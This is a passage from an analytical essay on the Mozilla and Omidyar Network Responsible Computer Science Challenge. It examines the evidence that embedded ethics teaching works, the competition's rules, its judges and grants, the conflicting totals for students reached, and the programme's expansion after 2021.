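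Almost all of these people had received ethics teaching. Of those whose degree requirements the researchers checked, 56% had to take a stand-alone ethics course, and nearly all the rest had compulsory modules. But Abdalla and colleagues had no comparison group of students without such teaching, who might have cared even less. The sample was also small and self-selected. The researchers looked at syllabuses from the six universities with the most respondents and found only one that explicitly addressed the moral responsibilities students would have as workers. Perhaps ethics courses don't affect how students look for jobs because the courses seldom discuss job searches.

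A larger survey is more encouraging, though it relies on self-reports. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) tested a questionnaire on two samples of American computing students and professionals, with 474 and 464 usable responses. In the second sample, people who had taken a computing ethics or professionalism course were more confident that they could handle ethical issues and that employers would respond to concerns. Respondents who scored higher on these two measures were also more likely to say they had acted on an ethical problem at work.

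But the same courses were also associated with slightly stronger "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology alone can solve any problem. A graduate who learns that every ethical problem has a technical fix has arguably learned the wrong thing. The survey cannot show whether the courses caused any of this, since people who already care about ethics may choose to take them. It also covered only dedicated courses, so it provides little evidence about embedded teaching, which Padiyath and colleagues acknowledged might produce a different pattern.

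The best direct evidence for the backers comes from the third Toronto study, from 2024, which looked at industrial and research placements. Horton and colleagues investigated whether modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own and helped them recognise and deal with ethical issues at work. Their results suggested that modules can do this, but they relied at least partly on students' own accounts of whether the modules had helped, and they called for further assessment. Nobody has yet shown that graduates of integrated courses build different software from other graduates.

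There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, whose work Abdalla and colleagues discuss, argued that people often behave unethically because they stop seeing the moral side of a decision, which they called "ethical fading". Someone who describes a choice in euphemisms, or makes it in many small steps, can break their own principles without noticing. More knowledge of ethics would not fix this. Defenders of integration could reply that they want to train attention more than knowledge, and that the way to do it is to practise on ordinary technical problems. That is a good reply, but Toronto students' scores fell between semesters, which counts against it.

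### Could graduates change the industry?

The launch announcement promised to help graduating engineers "drive a culture shift in the tech industry". Graduates may have some power to do this, because technology companies depend on skilled staff, and students have challenged firms including Facebook and Lockheed Martin at interviews and careers fairs. There may also be more support for such a shift than students realise. In Abdalla and colleagues' survey, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought that people in their field generally felt so strongly. A discussion in a compulsory technical class might at least show students that others share their concerns.

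Employers' incentives work against teaching ethics. Baker conceded in 2019 that employees may see only part of the system they are working on and have even less influence over their employer's business model. Graduates who badly need a job have less power still, and many of the survey's respondents were in that position. In earlier interviews, Ella Sarder and Fiesler found that students were reluctant to value ethics because they thought employers didn't. The letter's signatories could have helped change this, for instance by promising to ask about ethics when they hired engineers, but the letter contains no such promise.

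Leetaru criticized universities as well as employers. Two days before the launch, he argued in *Do We Need To Teach Ethics And Empathy To Data Scientists?* (Leetaru, 2018) that academics had weakened ethical review of research on human subjects, and so produced programmers who see research ethics as an obsolete obstacle. In *Even The Data Ethics Initiatives Don't Want To Talk About Data Ethics*, he was at first excited by the Challenge but doubted that it could reverse this trend. If students see their professors use people's data without consent, a module on consent will have little influence on them.

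The Challenge's organizers could have answered that it would also influence professors. Smith and colleagues later found that instructors who had a professional community to discuss ethics with were more likely to teach it, and a national competition is one way to build such a community. Their survey doesn't show whether the community or the teaching came first, though, and professors who teach ethics may not follow it in their own research.

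In her December 2018 essay, Baker called for changes to business models, incentives and regulation as well as education, and she wanted people with the right education to pursue those changes. Much of the improvement in the industry would then come from the reforms these people pursued. That is easier to believe than a culture shift driven by new graduates, but it makes the benefits of the Challenge depend on political and commercial decisions that its prizes could not secure.

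## How the competition worked and what it paid for

The prize money could pay for the time teachers needed to change their courses. The funders divided it into two stages. Stage 1 would pay teams to try out an idea at their own college, and Stage 2 would pay to spread the ideas that worked.

### The rules and the reasons for them

A professor at a US college or university could apply alone or with other professors, graduate students and teaching assistants. Applicants had nine weeks, until 13 December 2018, to submit what Mozilla called an "Initial Funding Concept". Stage 1 winners would find out in April 2019 and receive up to $150,000 each to develop and pilot changes to their syllabuses or teaching methods. In summer 2020 the judges would pick the most promising projects for Stage 2, worth up to another $200,000 each. Stage 2 winners would have a year to do the work, Nazerian reported.

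The restriction to existing courses meant ethics would reach students who would never choose an ethics elective. It was also practical, since a professor can usually change an assignment without the approval that a new course needs. But adding ethics to a course means cutting something else or giving students more work.

Schlesinger told Nazerian that he didn't want to prescribe a method because there might be good ideas the organisers hadn't considered. This was sensible, because nobody knew which method worked best and the winners' computer science programmes ranged in size from 87 students to 3,650, according to Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science*. But the freedom made the results hard to compare. At Bemidji State University in Minnesota, a panel of experts rated teaching modules, while researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore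 County, studied whether first-year students learned more from discussing ethics with their peers.

Pham also promised that the winners would release their materials and methods openly so that other colleges could adapt them. The United States has thousands of colleges, and with $3.5 million the funders could hardly have reached most of them any other way. But free materials don't solve every problem. In a November 2022 review of the first round, the Mozilla Foundation noted that some teachers at Santa Clara University were eager to cover ethics but felt they lacked the expertise.

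Finally, a pilot stage would stop the funders from spreading an idea that didn't work. Stage 1 winners heard in April 2019 and Stage 2 was due in summer 2020, so most teams would have had only about one academic year of teaching to show the judges. That is long enough to learn whether a module fits into a course and whether students tolerate it, but little else.

### The judges

Omidyar Network announced an independent committee of 20 judges in its launch release. They included Maria Klawe, the president of Harvey Mudd College, Joshua Cohen, an ethicist at Stanford, and Brenda Darden Wilkerson, who ran the Anita Borg Institute, an organisation for women in computing. In the end, 19 served and deliberated for three weeks.

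Neither launch announcement listed the judging criteria that Omidyar Network and Mozilla had written. The first criterion in a later call for proposals from Kenya, reposted by Opportunities for Africans, was whether a proposal fitted the programme's goal of educating engineers who think holistically. Almost any serious proposal would meet that criterion, so it doesn't explain how the judges chose in 2019.

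Two of the announced judges had ties to universities that won. Bobby Schnabel was a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, and Mary L. Gray of Microsoft Research was a fellow at Harvard. Review panels commonly ask judges to recuse themselves in such cases, but Mozilla and Omidyar Network did not mention any recusals when they announced the winners.

### Prizes or grants?

A prize, in the usual sense, rewards finished work. The $10 million Ansari X Prize, for example, went to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed spacecraft into space twice within two weeks, and the other teams got nothing. A grant pays for work the recipient has yet to do.

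The Stage 1 awards were grants, although the funders called them prizes. Washington University in St. Louis' *Computer Science & Engineering to launch ethics courses with Mozilla grant* describes a typical one, which gave Ron Cytron, a computer science professor, and several colleagues nearly $150,000 over 15 months. They planned to run competitions and role-playing exercises in which an algorithm would treat some students unfairly. The students would then work out why and try to make the algorithm fairer.

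Grants were a better choice than prizes because a prize leaves the risk with the entrants, and few professors could spend $150,000 in the hope of winning it back. But winning a grant is weaker evidence of quality than winning a prize. Winning Stage 1 meant that the judges liked a proposal, before anyone knew whether it would work. Stage 2, as planned, was closer to a prize because a team had to run a pilot before it could win, though the money was again for further work.

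### The Stage 1 winners

In April 2019 the judges chose 17 projects in 13 states, at institutions that included a community college and a Jesuit university. According to Omidyar Network, the winners shared $2.47 million, an average of about $145,000 each. The maximum was $150,000, which Scott (2019) reported that Bemidji State received. The judges therefore mainly decided who would get money, rather than how much. The announcements did not include the number of applicants, so it is impossible to tell how hard it was to win.

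About $1.03 million remained for Stage 2, enough for five awards at the $200,000 maximum. Awards of that size would have left 12 of the 17 projects without further funding.

All the winners were supposed to integrate ethics into computer science courses, but some did so more fully than others. At Columbia University, for example, Augustin Chaintreau planned an "ethical companion" to the ordinary textbook, with examples, case studies and problem sets that tied ethics to topics such as computer vision and algorithm design. By 2022 Columbia had added ethical content to a course on network analysis and was making it a core class in the major. The Mozilla Foundation's review did not mention the companion.

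A team from the University of Utah, Haverford College and Brown University planned to have students consider energy use and environmental impact while studying the algorithms behind bitcoin mining. Knowing how the algorithm works helps a student see why it uses so much electricity, so the two lessons support each other.

Georgia Tech's project is harder to classify because it integrated social responsibility into the degree, but not quite into the technical material. According to Georgia Tech's *Ellen Zegura Receives Mozilla Grant to Teach Social Responsibility in Computing*, students in computer science courses, starting with the introductory ones, would act out a company's internal discussion of a technology such as facial recognition, and a public meeting about whether to allow something like self-driving cars into an area. These exercises would work almost unchanged in a politics class,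 since students can argue about self-driving cars without knowing how the cars work. But engineers do have to attend meetings like these, and students in a required course can't avoid the exercises.

Bemidji State's proposal is the most doubtful of the four. Marty Wolf, a computer scientist, and Colleen Greer, a sociologist, planned workshops to help faculty at other institutions write and use ethics modules. The workshops would change a course only if attendees later revised it themselves. They also look more like Stage 2 work, since they would spread a method before anyone had piloted it. Still, Santa Clara's experience suggests teachers needed this kind of help, and the project later produced ready-made modules and more than 40 expert evaluations of them.

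Despite the ban on building new courses from scratch, Bemidji State, Washington University and the University at Buffalo each created a new course alongside their modules, and Haverford added a new required one. Either the ban was dropped or the winners didn't feel bound by it. Perhaps teachers who had written several modules wanted a whole course to put them in.

### What happened to Stage 2

Stage 2 came late. The funders had planned to finish making awards by July 2020, but Northeastern University's *Responsible Computer Science Challenge* gives the end date as April 2021. The pandemic closed campuses in the middle of the pilots and probably caused much of the delay, but perhaps not all of it, since Scott had reported in April 2019 that the Stage 2 announcement would come in winter 2020.

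The funders also seem to have abandoned the plan to pick a few winners. There appears to be no public list of Stage 2 awards, and the best evidence is Mozilla Foundation's *Form 990* (2022), its tax return for 2021. That year it made grants for "Responsible Computer Science" to 16 of the 17 Stage 1 projects:

| Stage 1 project | Grant in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Utah, with Haverford and Brown | $162,000 |
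| Allegheny, Berkeley, Bowdoin, Georgetown, Maryland (Baltimore County) | $64,800 each |
| Bemidji State, Buffalo, Columbia, Georgia Tech, Harvard, Miami Dade, Santa Clara, Washington University | $54,000 each |
| Northeastern | $53,866 |
| Colorado Boulder | $53,538 |
| UC Davis | none listed |

These grants add up to $1,025,404, almost exactly what Stage 1 had left over. The same 16 projects appear in the Mozilla Foundation's 2022 review, which also leaves out UC Davis. And at least one recipient described its new money as a Stage 2 award, in Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Ethics Lab & Dept. of Computer Science receive Mozilla grant*. So these were probably the Stage 2 awards. The tax return does not use that name, however, and some of the sums may be instalments of larger awards. (Spelman College, which had not won in Stage 1, received $50,000 under the same heading.)

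If this reading is right, nearly every project went on to Stage 2, and most got little more than a quarter of the advertised maximum. Utah's grant, the largest, was exactly three times the most common amount and went to a team from three colleges. The amounts look as if they were set by a formula rather than by competition. Omidyar Network had hinted that there would be little competition for Stage 2 when it wrote in April 2019 that the winners would "go on to participate in Stage II", although Mozilla was still describing Stage 2 as support for the most promising approaches.

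The change had some merit, because the pandemic had disrupted the pilots and the judges would have had poor evidence for ranking them. But the funders gave up the main benefit of having two stages, which was to put most of the remaining money into whatever had worked best, and $50,000 or $60,000 is not much for spreading a curriculum across the country. Georgetown had reached more than 200 students in Stage 1 and planned to use the new money to test its material with faculty at other universities. By late 2022 it had reached nearly 400 students in total. The Mozilla Foundation's review mentioned new programmes at Georgetown itself and one exercise available online, but no partner universities.

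Other projects did spread or become permanent. Northeastern made two permanent hires to keep teaching its modules, then used its own funds to extend the work to campuses in Britain and California, presumably because it thought the modules were worth having. Stanford, Tufts and the University of Toronto were among the institutions that adopted or studied Harvard's model. The Challenge was only partly responsible for that, as Harvard's programme was already two years old when the Stage 1 money arrived.

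### The playbook

The winners also wrote a guide together. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible CS Challenge awardees*, a group of them planned an online handbook on how they had done the work at their own institutions, and Mozilla had money to hire a designer. One of their models was Omidyar Network's Ethical OS toolkit.

The result seems to be the *Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook*, which the Mozilla Foundation and the participating colleges released in 2021. It has twenty sections by more than thirty authors, a few of them from colleges that had not won awards. Each section gives teachers questions to ask themselves, step-by-step checklists and case studies from the colleges. The playbook recommends working with other departments and "spiraling" the curriculum, or returning to responsible computing throughout the degree. Spiraling fits the Toronto finding that students'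 interest fades between modules.

The playbook also covers the problem that a young professor who spends months writing ethics exercises may have fewer research papers to show when the university decides on tenure. Ellen Zegura, who led the Georgia Tech project, said the playbook suggested ways to nudge universities into valuing this work. Its advice is practical and draws on experience, but the contributors were describing their own projects after two years, so it is not an independent evaluation.

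### How many students?

Mozilla has published three very different totals for the number of students reached. In its November 2022 review, the Mozilla Foundation credited the first American cohort with more than 100 classes for "more than 15,000 students". That total is too low, because the same review credits Berkeley alone with 20,000. Allegheny reported reaching over 700 students, Santa Clara about 600, Bowdoin and its partner Colby 464, and Georgetown nearly 400. Together with Berkeley, that makes about 22,000, not counting the other eleven projects.

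In 2023, when it introduced the judges for the next American round, the Mozilla Foundation gave the total as over 50,000 students in 100 courses at 19 colleges. The 17 winning projects involved 19 colleges because Haverford and Brown shared Utah's award. The new round can't explain the increase, since the judges had not yet chosen its winners. The total might include later classes or count some students more than once, or it might be wrong.

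The third figure is on Mozilla's wiki, which lists 26,385 students for the first American cohort and 31,889 for the second. The two cohorts together total more than 50,000, but Mozilla first used that number before the second had started. The wiki's figure for the first cohort is the most believable, because it fits what the colleges reported. By that count, the prize money came to about $133 per student.

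Roughly three-quarters of those students were at Berkeley, if both figures are right. Berkeley's team worked on three of the university's largest classes, which reached about 7,000 students a year. The national total therefore mostly reflects the size of Berkeley's classes. It also counts a student who did one short exercise the same as a student who spent a semester on the subject.

### The programme since 2021

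Mozilla renamed the programme the Responsible Computing Challenge in 2023, to bring in the humanities and other disciplines. That October it awarded $2,225,000 to 15 American institutions (Mozilla Foundation, 2023). The programme had begun expanding to Kenya and India in 2022, and it later added South Africa. At the University of Nairobi, the computing and philosophy departments planned to teach social effects together in two courses, one of them on data structures and algorithms (Mozilla Foundation, *2018 United States Cohort*). For 2026 Mozilla and the Mellon Foundation offered about ten American grants of up to $125,000 each over two years. Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity* still rules out ethics courses that don't connect to the rest of the curriculum, and it now requires open licensing. Mozilla's wiki lists nine winners, including Spelman and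 the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, both previous recipients.
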